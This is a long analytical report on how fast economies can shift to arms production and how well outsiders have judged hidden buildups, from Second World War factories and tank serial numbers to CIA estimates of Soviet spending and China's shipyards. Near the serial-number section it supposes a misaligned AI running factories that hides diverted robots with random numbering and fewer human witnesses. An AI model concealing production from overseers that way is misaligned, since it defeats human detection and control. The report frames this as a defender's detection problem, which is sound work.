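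American factories made no civilian cars from February 1942 to October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, so their switch to weapons was obvious. Someone building weapons during a boom might not have to cut civilian production. If output were doubling every year, they could put half of the new capacity into weapons and still sell 50% more cars than the year before.

These times may also be longer than a determined builder would need. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) rejects the popular idea that American war production was a miracle. The country had plentiful raw materials, skilled workers and two oceans to keep bombers away, yet political and labour disputes slowed production, which peaked only in late 1943 and early 1944. A dictatorship that had prepared for years, as Germany did when it rearmed in the 1930s, might do better, though outsiders might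 notice the preparations.

### Artillery shells since 2022

A modern economy can struggle to make even a simple weapon that has no civilian counterpart. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 created a sudden demand for 155 mm artillery shells. The United States responded by expanding a specialised industry and did not convert civilian factories on a large scale.

| Date | US output per month | Reported by |
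|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,500 | Defense One |
| 2023 | over 28,000 | Shephard Media |
| June 2025 | 40,000 | Defense One |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | Army Times |

The US Army repeatedly expected production of 155mm shells to rise faster than it did. In 2024 it expected to be making 70,000–80,000 a month by the end of the year, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. It then aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, and Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that it would miss that goal by just a few months. But output had already been stuck at 40,000 a month for almost a year, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025).

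A shortage of metal shell bodies is keeping the Army from reaching 100,000 155mm shells a month, according to an inspector general's finding summarised in Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). A new plant in Texas that was supposed to supply the bodies has not produced a single usable component, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The Army has also opened a plant in Kansas to fill and pack up to 12,000 shells a month, as described in the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*, but it can't help much while there are too few bodies to fill.

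Output has grown about 2.5-fold in four years, or roughly 25% a year, despite an urgent need and plenty of public money. This pace should worry defenders as much as builders, because a defender that plans to rearm once it sees a threat would have to go through all the same steps, starting later.

### How fast robot production could grow

Someone planning a future buildup might want robots more than shells. Denain and Rivière (2026), in the Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how quickly factories could make them if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that demand would jump at the end of 2027 and that money would hardly be a constraint. The last two columns give annual production rates at the end of 2030.

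| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable by end of 2030 | Harder but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

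Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend in humanoid robots, because it starts from very few machines and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

The projections are based partly on how industries responded to earlier jumps in demand. The table shows the factor by which output multiplied each year before and after each jump. The last column gives the doubling time at the later rate.

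| Case | Before | After | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1x | 1.7x | 16 months |

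In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for robots would mean doubling times of 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for drones, arms and wheeled robots. The range leaves out the extremes in their table, where the factor rose 4.65-fold for rubber and only about 1.2-fold for FPV (first-person-view) drones, small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Six cases this different can't give a precise estimate, and Denain and Rivière leave open whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

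Denain and Rivière also examine how the time needed to build or convert factories would hold production back. A new factory usually takes 10–12 months in China, or 6–9 at best, and at least two years in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. American companies can refit an existing car plant in 6–10 months, and Ford took 8–10 months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Ford's conversion was faster than most of the wartime ones, but the plant was still making vehicles for the same company.

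Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The American aircraft industry expanded from 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 175 million by December 1943, so a large economy could clearly build the space if its government and companies made it a high enough priority.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads, and factories make about 3 million of those a year worldwide. Even if all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after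 a demand shock, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. By contrast, factories already make 7 billion cameras a year, far more than robots would need.

These forecasts assume that people run the factories. They leave out robots building other robots and superintelligent AI directing the work, so they describe the first years of a boom better than the later ones.

### A million drones

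Drones are the clearest example of how growth changes the problem. In 2025 the world made about 16 million, mostly small civilian models, so making a million took about 23 days. At 300 million a year, the low end of the range the Epoch study calls ambitious but physically plausible for the end of 2030, that would take about 1.2 days. A company with a tenth of that market would make a million in about 12 days.

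A million diverted drones would be 6.25% of output at the 2025 rate, but only 0.33% if factories made 300 million a year. With a 1% measurement error, a defender would probably notice the missing million today, but might overlook almost 10 million in the larger industry.

Before a million civilian drones could serve as an air force, each would need an explosive charge and a fuse, a radio link that survives jamming, and a pilot or software to guide it. Charges for small drones are simpler than artillery shells, but making a million shells at the American rate of March 2026 would take 28 months. Ukraine's workshops have shown that people can build military drones without large factories, but the drones still need explosives.

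### What robots and AI would speed up

AI could probably help most with planning. In 1942 a maker of handbag frames wanted to produce a loading device for rapid-fire guns, but the design called for a casting, which he lacked the machines to finish. He redesigned the part in pressed steel, which his presses could handle, and halved its weight. An AI that knew every machine in a country could look for thousands of such substitutions at once. It could also replace the managers who were scarce in 1942, and if it already controlled the factories, conversion would not have to wait for months of negotiation over profits.

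Training would also take less time. Once one robot had learned to weld stainless steel, its owner could copy the software to the rest, and would not have to train replacements for workers who quit. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before capable robots exist, which could save some of that time earlier. Robots could also work nights. In 1942, Nelson complained that too few plants were running second and third shifts.

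AI and robots could speed up some parts of retooling but not others. A general-purpose robot can pick up a different tool, but it can't press a new part without a new die, or forge a shell body without a forge. The aircraft connecting rod would still need its 93 operations unless someone found a better design. AI could order the right machines sooner, but somebody would still have to build and deliver them. Physical testing also takes time that planning can't remove, and so does producing metal and explosives, though robots might eventually expand the supply of both materials.

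Willow Run took 40 months to reach full production, including 27 between its first flight and its peak. If AI had cut those 27 months to six, the plant would have reached full production in 19 months, most of them spent constructing and equipping the building. In a boom, a weapons builder might already own suitable plants with general-purpose machines, and would then be waiting mainly for things civilian industry doesn't make, such as shell bodies, warheads and fuses.

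## How well outsiders have judged war potential from economic data

How soon a defender has to act depends partly on the other side's *war potential*, the military output its economy could support if it turned to war. Outsiders usually estimate this from incomplete data. Historians have used records that opened later to check some of the estimates for two state buildups, those of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

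### German rearmament during a recovery

Nazi Germany is probably the closest historical match to a buildup inside a boom. When Hitler took power in January 1933, Germany had about six million registered unemployed and many idle factories. Any recovery would have raised steel output and engineering employment, so foreign observers could learn little about rearmament from those changes alone.

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks or military aircraft, so the armed forces disguised theirs as civilian machines. The army ordered its first mass-produced tank, the Panzer I, as an "agricultural tractor", and the Heinkel He 111 bomber was first shown to the public as an airliner. Allied inspectors had left in 1927, and the disguises mattered less after March 1935, when Germany announced that it had an air force and brought back conscription.

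Germany hid its arms spending more thoroughly. In 1933 a group of large companies set up the Metallurgical Research Society, or Mefo, a dummy firm run by staff from the military and the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. An arms manufacturer that delivered an order received a Mefo bill, a promise of later payment, instead of money from the budget. The manufacturer could sell the bill to a bank for cash, and the bank could sell it on to the Reichsbank. The state guaranteed these bills, but they appeared neither in its budget nor in the Reichsbank's published statements.

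Mefo bills paid for about half of Germany's weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. A foreign analyst with perfect budget figures would therefore have missed that spending. But by April 1938 Mefo had issued 12 billion Reichsmarks of bills on a capital of 1 million, and no real metals firm could have borrowed 12,000 times its capital. An analyst who learned the value of the bills in circulation might have guessed that the state was behind Mefo without inspecting any factories.

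Britain studied German industry through its Industrial Intelligence Centre (IIC), a small office under Desmond Morton, who had worried since the 1920s about how German and Soviet factories might convert to war production. The army, navy and air force each studied their own German counterpart, with limited coordination.

British officials suspected early on that Germany was rearming for war. In January 1934 the senior civil servant Warren Fisher described Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy". The historian Gill Bennett notes that from that year British military planners assumed they might have to fight Germany by the end of 1939. They were right to within a few months, but this was a political judgement that nobody could have derived from factory data.

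Estimates of the German air force were less reliable, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The Air Ministry at first assumed that Germany would expand at roughly the pace the RAF would have chosen, so it underestimated German growth. Later in the decade, British officials feared a knockout blow from the air. Hitler encouraged such fears by falsely telling visiting British ministers in March 1935 that Germany had already caught up with Britain in the air.

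The public debate was no better. In Germany, sending information about the air force abroad was high treason, and *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in the journal Aircraft Engineering, said this made it very hard to separate probable truths from obvious falsehoods. In the same issue, *The Production of Military Aeroplanes* (1939) said that estimates ranged from the extremely cautious to the ridiculous, usually depending on "the temperament of the forecaster".

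German records later showed that in September 1938, the month of the Munich agreement, the Luftwaffe's staff thought the force lacked the means for a decisive bombing campaign against Britain. Wark (2010), in *The Ultimate Enemy*, argues that faulty intelligence assessments were crucial in shaping appeasement. Other historians think the British government was well informed about most aspects of German rearmament. Both could be largely right, because a government can know that its rival is building bombers but misjudge their purpose.

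Early in the war, British planners noticed that Germany had more front-line aircraft than its factories and flying schools could sustain through a long campaign. They thought this might mean Germany was planning a short, decisive offensive. A country preparing for a long war would presumably have put more into replacements, so the ratio of front-line aircraft to replacement capacity was a better clue to German plans than the number of aircraft.

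British analysts also tried to calculate how large a force Germany could sustain, by subtracting civilians' minimum needs from its estimated industrial capacity. Many believed in 1939 that the German economy was already close to its limit. Yet, as the economic historian Mark Harrison points out in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence* (2003), Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 despite heavy bombing. That is a doubling time of about 23 months, achieved without robots. Harrison's explanation is that the "minimum" is rarely a sharp limit, since people at war find ways to do without things they used to consider essential.

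### Counting tanks by their serial numbers

In early 1943, a group at the American embassy in London began to estimate German production from the markings on captured equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the method and compares the estimates with German records.

Earlier estimates had relied on pre-war output figures or on tables of the equipment German divisions were supposed to have. Agents and prisoners gave so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for almost any figure, and they usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

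The markings were better evidence because German manufacturers needed them to be accurate. They stamped serial numbers, dates and makers' names on their products to trace defects and keep track of spare parts. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N, and the Allies capture k of them at random. If m is the highest number they find, a good estimate of the total is

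N̂ = m + m/k − 1

For example, they might capture five tanks, numbered 14, 27, 52, 61 and 80. They haven't seen 75 of the numbers below 80, and these fall into five gaps, so the average gap is 15. They can expect a gap of about the same size above 80, which gives an estimate of 95 tanks. If 95 is the true total, the standard error is about 16 tanks with a sample of five, and about four with a sample of 20.

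This method needs no baseline, so unpredictable growth distorts its results much less than those of a test for unusual output. But it assumes that the Allies are as likely to capture a new tank as an old one. If the newest tanks haven't reached the front yet, the estimate will be too low, and fast growth makes that error bigger.

Real serial numbers had gaps. When German factories changed a tank's design, they started the new model in a fresh block of 100 and left the rest of the old block unused. The analysts noticed that captured numbers were concentrated in the lower part of each block. For the Mark II tank, 42% ended in 00–25 and only 10% in 76–100. They used this imbalance to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped.

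The results for average monthly tank production were far better than the combined British and American estimate from August 1942:

| Month | Serial numbers | Ordinary intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Ordinary intelligence estimates of German tank production were about eight times too high for June 1940. Ruggles and Brodie blame a myth of German invincibility that grew after the quick victories in Poland and France. Estimates of German tyre output were also too high. Other methods had put it at 900,000 to 1.2 million a month, while an estimate based on tyre markings was 175,500, close to the 186,100 in German records. The first tyre study used only about 0.3% of the tyres made.

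Shortly before D-Day the analysts had two Panther tanks to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried its mould number. On the second tank, about 20 tyres came from one company, and their highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could make, so the analysts could work out how many Panthers the wheels would supply after allowing for replacements. They estimated 270 a month for February 1944, and the true figure was 276.

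The same kind of reasoning failed badly with the V-1 flying bomb. The analysts couldn't decipher the numbers on finished bombs, so they counted components and estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably made no more than 6,000, because the assembly plants had run short of sheet metal while the component makers kept producing parts. The analysts knew that their estimate didn't fit the rate of German launches, but couldn't explain why.

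They also underestimated production of assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis) by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943. Their field teams had neglected to collect the markings, and one collector was reputed to favor Panther tanks. Separate estimates of gun production indicated the correct level, but the group didn't adopt them. The first study of the V-2 rocket missed 1,230 rockets, mostly because Germany had used many early ones in tests and numbered them in a separate series.

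A defender in peacetime could also use serial numbers to check for hidden production. The robot maker imagined earlier hides 60,000 of the 1,060,000 robots it makes. If it numbers them all in one series and diverts them evenly through the year, about 6% of the robots its customers own will have numbers above one million. An inspector who looked at 100 of those robots at random would almost certainly find at least one. But the company could defeat this check by giving the diverted robots their own series, as Germany did with its test rockets.

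### The CIA's doubled estimate of Soviet spending

The Soviet Union published only one figure a year for its defence budget. In the 1970s and early 1980s it was always between 17 and 18 billion rubles, which by 1980 was 2.8% of gross national product. Harrison calls this figure "a transparent lie". He cites two former Soviet officials who said the government moved spending on weapons and military research into the part of the budget for developing the national economy. Like the Mefo bills, this made a buildup look like ordinary economic activity.

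The CIA ignored the official figure and used what it called building blocks. It estimated how much of each item the Soviet armed forces bought or used, multiplied each quantity by a price and added up the results:

spending = Σ q_i·p_i

Here q_i is the quantity of item i and p_i is its price in rubles. When the CIA didn't know a ruble price, it estimated what the item would cost to make in the United States and multiplied that by a ruble–dollar ratio. For example, suppose 1,000 tanks would cost $500,000 each and the ratio is 0.3 rubles to the dollar. The estimate is then 150 million rubles. If the correct ratio is 0.6, the estimate doubles to 300 million rubles, though the number of tanks hasn't changed.

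In spring 1976 the CIA announced that it was roughly doubling its estimate of Soviet defence spending in rubles. Its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defence rose from 6–8% to 11–13%. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put spending at 40–45 billion rubles in 1970 and 52–57 billion in 1976, both in 1970 prices.

The CIA said the revision didn't imply that Soviet forces were any larger. It had concluded that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles to make than it had assumed, which meant that the arms industry was less efficient than it had thought. *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker 1980), a RAND economist's statement to Congress, describes the ruble–dollar ratios as the method's most vulnerable point. Satellite photographs could show Soviet bases, but not the insides of factories or the prices of weapons.

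Many people didn't believe the CIA's explanation. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a critical article from the time, noted that the revision had also doubled procurement's share of military spending, to 40%, and took this to mean that the CIA now thought the weapons were more numerous or more capable. If total spending was revised from 100 to 200, procurement would have gone from 20 to 80 and everything else from 80 to 120. This fits a price error that was worst for military hardware, so it isn't strong evidence of extra weapons. But the CIA kept its detailed data secret, so outsiders had little way to check.

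The new figure also left Soviet intentions unclear. Becker reports that hawkish critics treated it as fresh proof of a Soviet drive for military superiority. Representative Les Aspin drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Soviet government would find it much harder to expand its forces further without imposing severe hardship on its people. A higher cost for the same army could reflect either greater determination or less room to grow.

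Some critics preferred to start from Soviet statistics. William Lee, a former CIA employee, subtracted civilian deliveries from the Soviet machinery industry's output and treated most of the remainder as weapons. With this method, small errors in the totals can be large relative to the remainder. If output is 100, civilian deliveries are 80 and each figure has an independent error of 3, the remainder is 20 with an error of about 4. A 1937 document shows that Soviet officials understood how published figures on heavy industry could reveal the volume of military procurement.

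The Soviet archives still haven't produced an agreed answer. These are some of the estimates that Harrison compares for 1980:

| Estimate | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high | 107 | 17.3% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, as revealed from 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

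If the figure revealed from 1989 is complete, the CIA's estimate for 1980 was almost double actual spending. But people soon began to suspect that the figure still left out some military spending. Harrison also examines a photocopied Soviet report, dated January 1981, which suggests that spending was higher than any of these estimates, though he can't be sure the document is genuine. The 1976 revision therefore corrected an error the CIA had found, but may not have made its estimate more accurate.

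Even with perfect data, estimates of military spending would depend on whose prices the analyst used. *Many Burdens of Defense*, a CIA essay on measuring the cost of Soviet forces, noted that defence took about 8% of Soviet GNP in ruble prices but 11% in dollar prices. The same problem affects estimates of Russian spending today. War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, calculates that the United States spends about ten times as much as Russia at market exchange rates, but about four times as much after adjusting for what the money can buy in each country.

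### Would these methods work in a faster economy?

Counting objects worked better than estimating totals for both wartime Germany and the Soviet Union, and it would probably work better in an automated economy too. The serial-number estimates for tanks were within 10% of German records for 1941 and 1942, and the CIA could double its estimate of what Soviet forces cost without changing its estimate of their size. Counting failed when analysts counted the wrong things, such as V-1 components, or didn't collect a proper sample.

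Estimates measured in money would become less reliable as growth sped up. In 1980 the CIA was still using prices from 1970, and Becker thought these old prices had become the main source of possible error. If factories halved the cost of making robots within a year, a price list could go out of date just as quickly. The CIA also had time to correct itself, because it thought Soviet defence spending was growing by only 4–5% a year. A defender in an economy that doubled every year would not have time to spend a year or more on a revision, as the CIA did before 1976.

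Outsiders would also have to produce their estimates faster. The main wartime study of German motor vehicles came out in April 1944, with full coverage only to the end of 1942. In an economy that doubled every year, figures 16 months old would miss 60% of current capacity. The same group estimated V-2 production with a lag of only about two weeks, which would miss less than 3%. But it got its data from rockets that had already landed, and a defender would want estimates before any were fired.

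The serial-number analysts also benefited from human carelessness. After German tank makers had to replace their names with secret codes in 1940, Krupp's works at Magdeburg filed the name off its old nameplates and stamped the code on them. Inspectors kept using their old numbered stamps, which helped the Allies identify other firms. A misaligned AI that ran a factory could give every product a random number and keep the key in a database. It would also employ fewer people who might talk, as Soviet defectors did when they supplied some of the spending totals that reached the West, including figures well above the CIA's earlier estimates.

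Perhaps the biggest difference is that Britain and the United States already knew whom to watch. Fisher had picked out Germany by 1934, and the CIA always knew that it should be counting the Soviet army. If the builder were a small group or an AI system working through one of thousands of fast-growing firms, the defender would first have to find the right firm. The German and Soviet cases provide little evidence on whether a defender could do that.

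## China's shipyards: commercial output and naval potential

One state-owned company builds nearly all of China's modern warships, in yards that commercial satellites can photograph, so outsiders know which firm to watch. It is much harder for them to judge how far the rest of China's shipbuilding industry could also serve the navy.

Chinese shipbuilding has already grown about as fast as the argument requires. Between 2000 and 2010, the number of active yards rose from 46 to 296 and their yearly output grew about 38-fold, according to *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025). Output therefore doubled about every 1.9 years, slightly faster than in the slowest case of Binder's automated economy.

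China's boom didn't hide the growth of its navy. In *Does America Face a “Ship Gap” With China?*, Biddle and Labs (2025) report that the Chinese navy grew from 220 battle-force ships two decades ago to 400 now, while the American navy grew from 282 to 295. Outsiders could follow this growth because a finished destroyer is easy to tell from a tanker. But China wasn't trying to hide its destroyers, so this is only modest evidence that a boom can't hide a fleet. It is even weaker evidence that a boom can't hide capacity, meaning the yards, workers and merchant ships that could turn to military work later.

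### Sorting 307 shipyards

*Ship Wars*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sorts the 307 Chinese shipyards active between 2019 and 2024 by how closely they are tied to the defence industry. The researchers used production data, company information, satellite images and Chinese-language documents. *Murky Waters*, a shorter CSIS companion piece, puts the number of shipbuilding records at more than 4,500.

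The table gives the merchant ships that each tier built. CSSC is the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, the world's largest shipbuilder.

| Tier | Yards | Merchant ships | Gross tons (millions) | Share of output | Share for foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CSSC yards known to build warships | 12 | 434 | 28.1 | 17% | 75% |
| 2: other CSSC yards | 23 | 659 | 37.5 | 23% | 76% |
| 3: yards of other state-owned firms | 46 | 1,034 | 39.3 | 24% | 58% |
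| 4: private or foreign-owned yards | 226 | 2,325 | 59.3 | 36% | 71% |

The yards that build China's warships are also some of its biggest merchant builders. Between 2019 and 2023, four Tier 1 shipbuilding centres launched at least 39 warships and 19 million gross tons of merchant ships. CSSC's 35 yards make up 11% of the total but built 40% of the tonnage. The average merchant ship from a Tier 1 yard measured about 65,000 gross tons, compared with 26,000 in Tier 4.

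Their customers include firms from countries that worry about the Chinese navy. Evergreen, a Taiwanese shipping company, got about 15% of its current fleet from Tier 1 yards, and some of its green container ships were built beside China's newest aircraft carrier.

The tiers reflect ownership and known military links, so they are a poor guide to how many warships each yard could build. China's most productive yard, New Times Shipbuilding, is in the lowest tier because it is private. Funaiole and colleagues found no direct evidence that Tier 2 yards build warships, but think they may make components or hull sections for Tier 1 yards, some of which are adjacent to them. Warship sections would be hard to distinguish from other steelwork in satellite images.

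### One company for tankers and destroyers

China's government has brought commercial and naval shipbuilding together. Its policy of *military-civil fusion* aims to remove barriers between the commercial and defence sectors so that technology, staff and equipment can move between them. In 2019 the government merged CSSC with its largest domestic rival, which had been a separate company since 1999. The combined group had $120 billion of assets and employs more than 200,000 people.

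Arms brought in only 23% of CSSC's revenue in 2023, while the average for major defence firms was 56%. Funaiole and colleagues estimate that CSSC earned at least $66 billion from exporting ships between 2019 and 2024. They assumed that its share of export revenue matched its 40% share of tonnage, because the company's filings don't give the breakdown.

Income from merchant ships probably helps pay for docks, research and maintenance that the navy also needs. In turn, naval contracts helped Chinese yards stay open when merchant orders collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and foreign competitors shrank or closed. Rules that force companies to name their beneficial owners would help little here, because the Chinese state's ownership of CSSC is already public. Outsiders don't know how the company divides its costs between tankers and destroyers, and there may be no correct way to divide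 the cost of a shared crane.

Funaiole (2026), in *Charting a New Course*, told a congressional subcommittee that CSIS research had found "no practical way" to separate commercial from military activity at many leading yards. Ownership, finance and responsibility for production often overlap. Funaiole also acknowledged that warships and merchant ships have substantially different design and construction requirements, and that building both may make individual yards less efficient.

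Both statements can be true, because one is about shipyards and the other is about ships. The shipyards are the hard part, as they were under the naval treaties, and they matter more to a defender who wants to know how many warships China could build in five years' time.

### The 232-to-1 slide

The most famous estimate of that potential comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that circulated online in 2023. It puts Chinese shipbuilding capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and American capacity at less than 100,000, which makes China's at least 232 times greater. In *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*, Trevithick (2023) reports that the Navy confirmed the slide was genuine. A spokesperson said that it was part of a general briefing on strategic competition, drew on public sources and provided "context and trends" rather than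 a detailed study of commercial shipbuilding.

The slide uses plain gross tons, which measure the volume inside a ship, so an empty cargo hold counts as much as a compartment of the same size full of electronics. Shipbuilders also use compensated gross tons, which adjust for how complicated a ship is to build. On that measure, a chemical tanker can count four times as much as a container ship, according to StrategyPage's *Sea Transportation*.

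The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in American output. Suppose an American yard began delivering one 200,000-gross-ton container ship a year, a size that CSSC's yards can already exceed. American output would triple and the ratio would fall from 232 to about 78, although the United States couldn't build any more destroyers than before.

People often repeat the figure as if it measured warships. CSIS's *The Threat of China's Shipbuilding Empire* gives a ratio of over 230 for "naval shipbuilding capacity", and Sitaraman's *Allied Shipyards, American Strength* applies the 232 figure to "military-relevant shipbuilding". The same slide projects a much smaller advantage in fleet size. China's fleet would grow from 355 ships in 2020 to 475 in 2035, when it would be about one and a half times as large as a US fleet of 305 to 317.

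The slide also includes an estimate that naval work provides more than 70% of China's shipbuilding revenue. Trevithick points out that nobody outside the U.S. Navy knows how it calculated this share. The estimate is hard to reconcile with CSSC's 23%, because CSSC builds virtually all of China's modern fleet and many other yards build only merchant ships. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the Chinese navy's share of the country's shipbuilding spending much lower, at about one-sixth. If the lower figures are right, China relies less on naval work than the slide implies and has more civilian capacity it could try to convert.

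The best argument against using the ratio to measure naval power is that the two countries are much closer in warships than in merchant ships. Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral who wants the United States to build more warships, writes in *China’s kicking our butts in warship-building* (2025) that China builds 200 merchant ships for every American one but that the gap in warships is smaller. He thinks falling behind in warships is more dangerous, and a small lead in destroyers could matter more in a battle than an enormous lead in bulk carriers.

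Biddle and Labs offer the best defence of the ratio. They accept that most Chinese output is commercial and that modern warships are much more complex, but argue that commercial yards could learn to build them during a long war. They cite the United States, which entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier and ended it with 28 large carriers and 71 escort carriers. It had no amphibious ships in 1940 and 2,547 by the end of the war. Japan started with the more skilled navy but couldn't replace its losses.

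The comparison is weaker for a surprise attack, because warships now take so long to build. American yards could finish a carrier in a little over a year during the Second World War but need 11 years today. Biddle and Labs say that China builds carriers and nuclear submarines in about half the time American yards take, which is still more than five years for a carrier. A merchant yard building its first carrier would presumably need longer. American forces could also strike Chinese yards, though destroying so large an industry would be a massive undertaking and could lead to nuclear escalation.

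The slide therefore gives some indication of who could replace sunken ships in the third or fourth year of a war, but it is poor evidence that China could secretly turn its merchant yards into a decisive fleet before anyone responded.

### What a merchant yard would need

*Murky Waters* says that commercial production lines can switch to naval work in wartime, but doesn't estimate how long this would take. A large commercial yard already has cranes, docks and people who can weld thick steel. CSIS's *Revisiting the Relationship Between Economic and Sea Power* describes merchant and naval shipbuilding as distinct businesses that share suppliers and workers.

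A warship takes far more work to build than its size suggests. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that one aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. The difference in cost is even larger, with unofficial estimates putting China's third carrier at $6–8 billion, the price of 43 to 62 new supertankers at $130–140 million each. Much of the difference presumably goes on combat systems such as radars, weapons and aircraft catapults, which a tanker yard has no experience of installing.

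Skilled workers may be the next thing in short supply. According to Sitaraman, only nine of the more than 150 American shipyards have the scale, certification and capital to build major warships. They compete for welders, pipefitters and naval architects, and security clearances slow hiring further. China has a much larger shipbuilding workforce, so it would probably find skilled workers more easily. But even its state-owned Tier 3 yards lack the security-cleared staff and the infrastructure for sensitive military projects, which would make using them more expensive.

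Engines have been a bottleneck for China as well. Between 2001 and 2022, Chinese factories made at least 528 diesel engines for the navy under licence from two European firms. This was legal because the engines were dual-use. One of the firms said it hadn't designed any of them specifically for military purposes.

Although the engines were dual-use, outsiders could use records of them to check the size of the fleet. Funaiole cites figures from a Swedish research institute that match 144 engines to 72 small frigates, and probably another 66 to 33 destroyers, or two per ship. A defender who knew that ratio could compare engine production with the number of hulls, much as the wartime analysts estimated Panther production from tyre moulds. But the check gets weaker as China builds more engines of its own design. By 2018 the Pentagon thought China was nearly self-sufficient in naval gas turbines,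 the other main type of warship engine.

According to the Navy's slide, more than 50 Chinese dry docks could physically hold an aircraft carrier. CSIS's *In the Shadow of Warships* shows one of them switching from commercial to naval work. In May 2020 a container ship for a French company occupied a dock at the Jiangnan yard in Shanghai, and by January 2021 China's third carrier was in the same dock. The switch took less than eight months, but Jiangnan was already an experienced naval yard.

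A dock can't be used to build container ships while a carrier fills it, which gives the defender another way to notice a large conversion. Foreign buyers take nearly 70% of the tonnage that Chinese yards build, and in January 2025 those yards held about 62% of the world's orders for merchant ships. If China gave a large share of its docks to the navy, many foreign shipping companies would receive their ships late. Delays from a smaller shift would be easier to explain as ordinary, especially if new docks were opening at the same time.

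### Ferries that can carry tanks

China can also use merchant ships for military work without turning them into warships. Roll-on/roll-off ships, or ro-ros, have ramps that let cars and lorries drive aboard, and military vehicles can use the same ramps. The Chinese armed forces have included civilian ro-ros in amphibious assault exercises and have refitted some to meet military requirements. China is building more of them, and its growing car exports give it a commercial reason to do so.

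A defender can't learn much from finding military features on a new Chinese civilian ship. Since 2015, Chinese technical standards have required new civilian ships for the country's own fleet to meet military specifications. If every new ferry has to meet them, ferries bought to carry tourists will be similar to those bought to carry tanks.

Sadler's testimony to Congress (2026) describes a 2015 regulation that requires military training for civilian "transport support teams" on ships, railways, aircraft and roads. More of this training, or a sudden withdrawal of ferries from their normal routes, may be better evidence of an approaching military operation than the number of ferries. But China could explain either as an exercise, and repeated exercises would make observers less likely to react.

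Special landing equipment is a stronger sign of a military buildup. Satellite images of a shipbuilding base in Guangzhou show barges with long extendable ramps, which Funaiole and colleagues think are probably for landing troops. Ordinary ferries unload at ports, so there is much less commercial demand for such barges.

Merchant ships can also do military work while carrying cargo. *Chinese Cargo Ships Clandestinely Gather Signals Intelligence* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a report that China uses its commercial fleet to spy around the world. Such a ship would have real customers and a real schedule, so tracking its route would reveal little about any spying.

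### The Zhong Da 79

On Christmas Day 2025, photographs appeared online of a small Chinese cargo ship carrying missile launchers in modified shipping containers on its deck. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* reported at least 48 launch cells, along with radars, decoy launchers and a rapid-fire gun for shooting down incoming missiles. Satellite images confirmed that the ship was in Shanghai.

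Within days, workers had removed most of the launchers from the ship, the Zhong Da 79, and replaced them with a catapult for combat drones. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026) reports that the ship originally had 60 launch tubes and describes the catapult as a row of connected trucks, each carrying a section of electromagnetic rail. The track was only 120–150 feet long.

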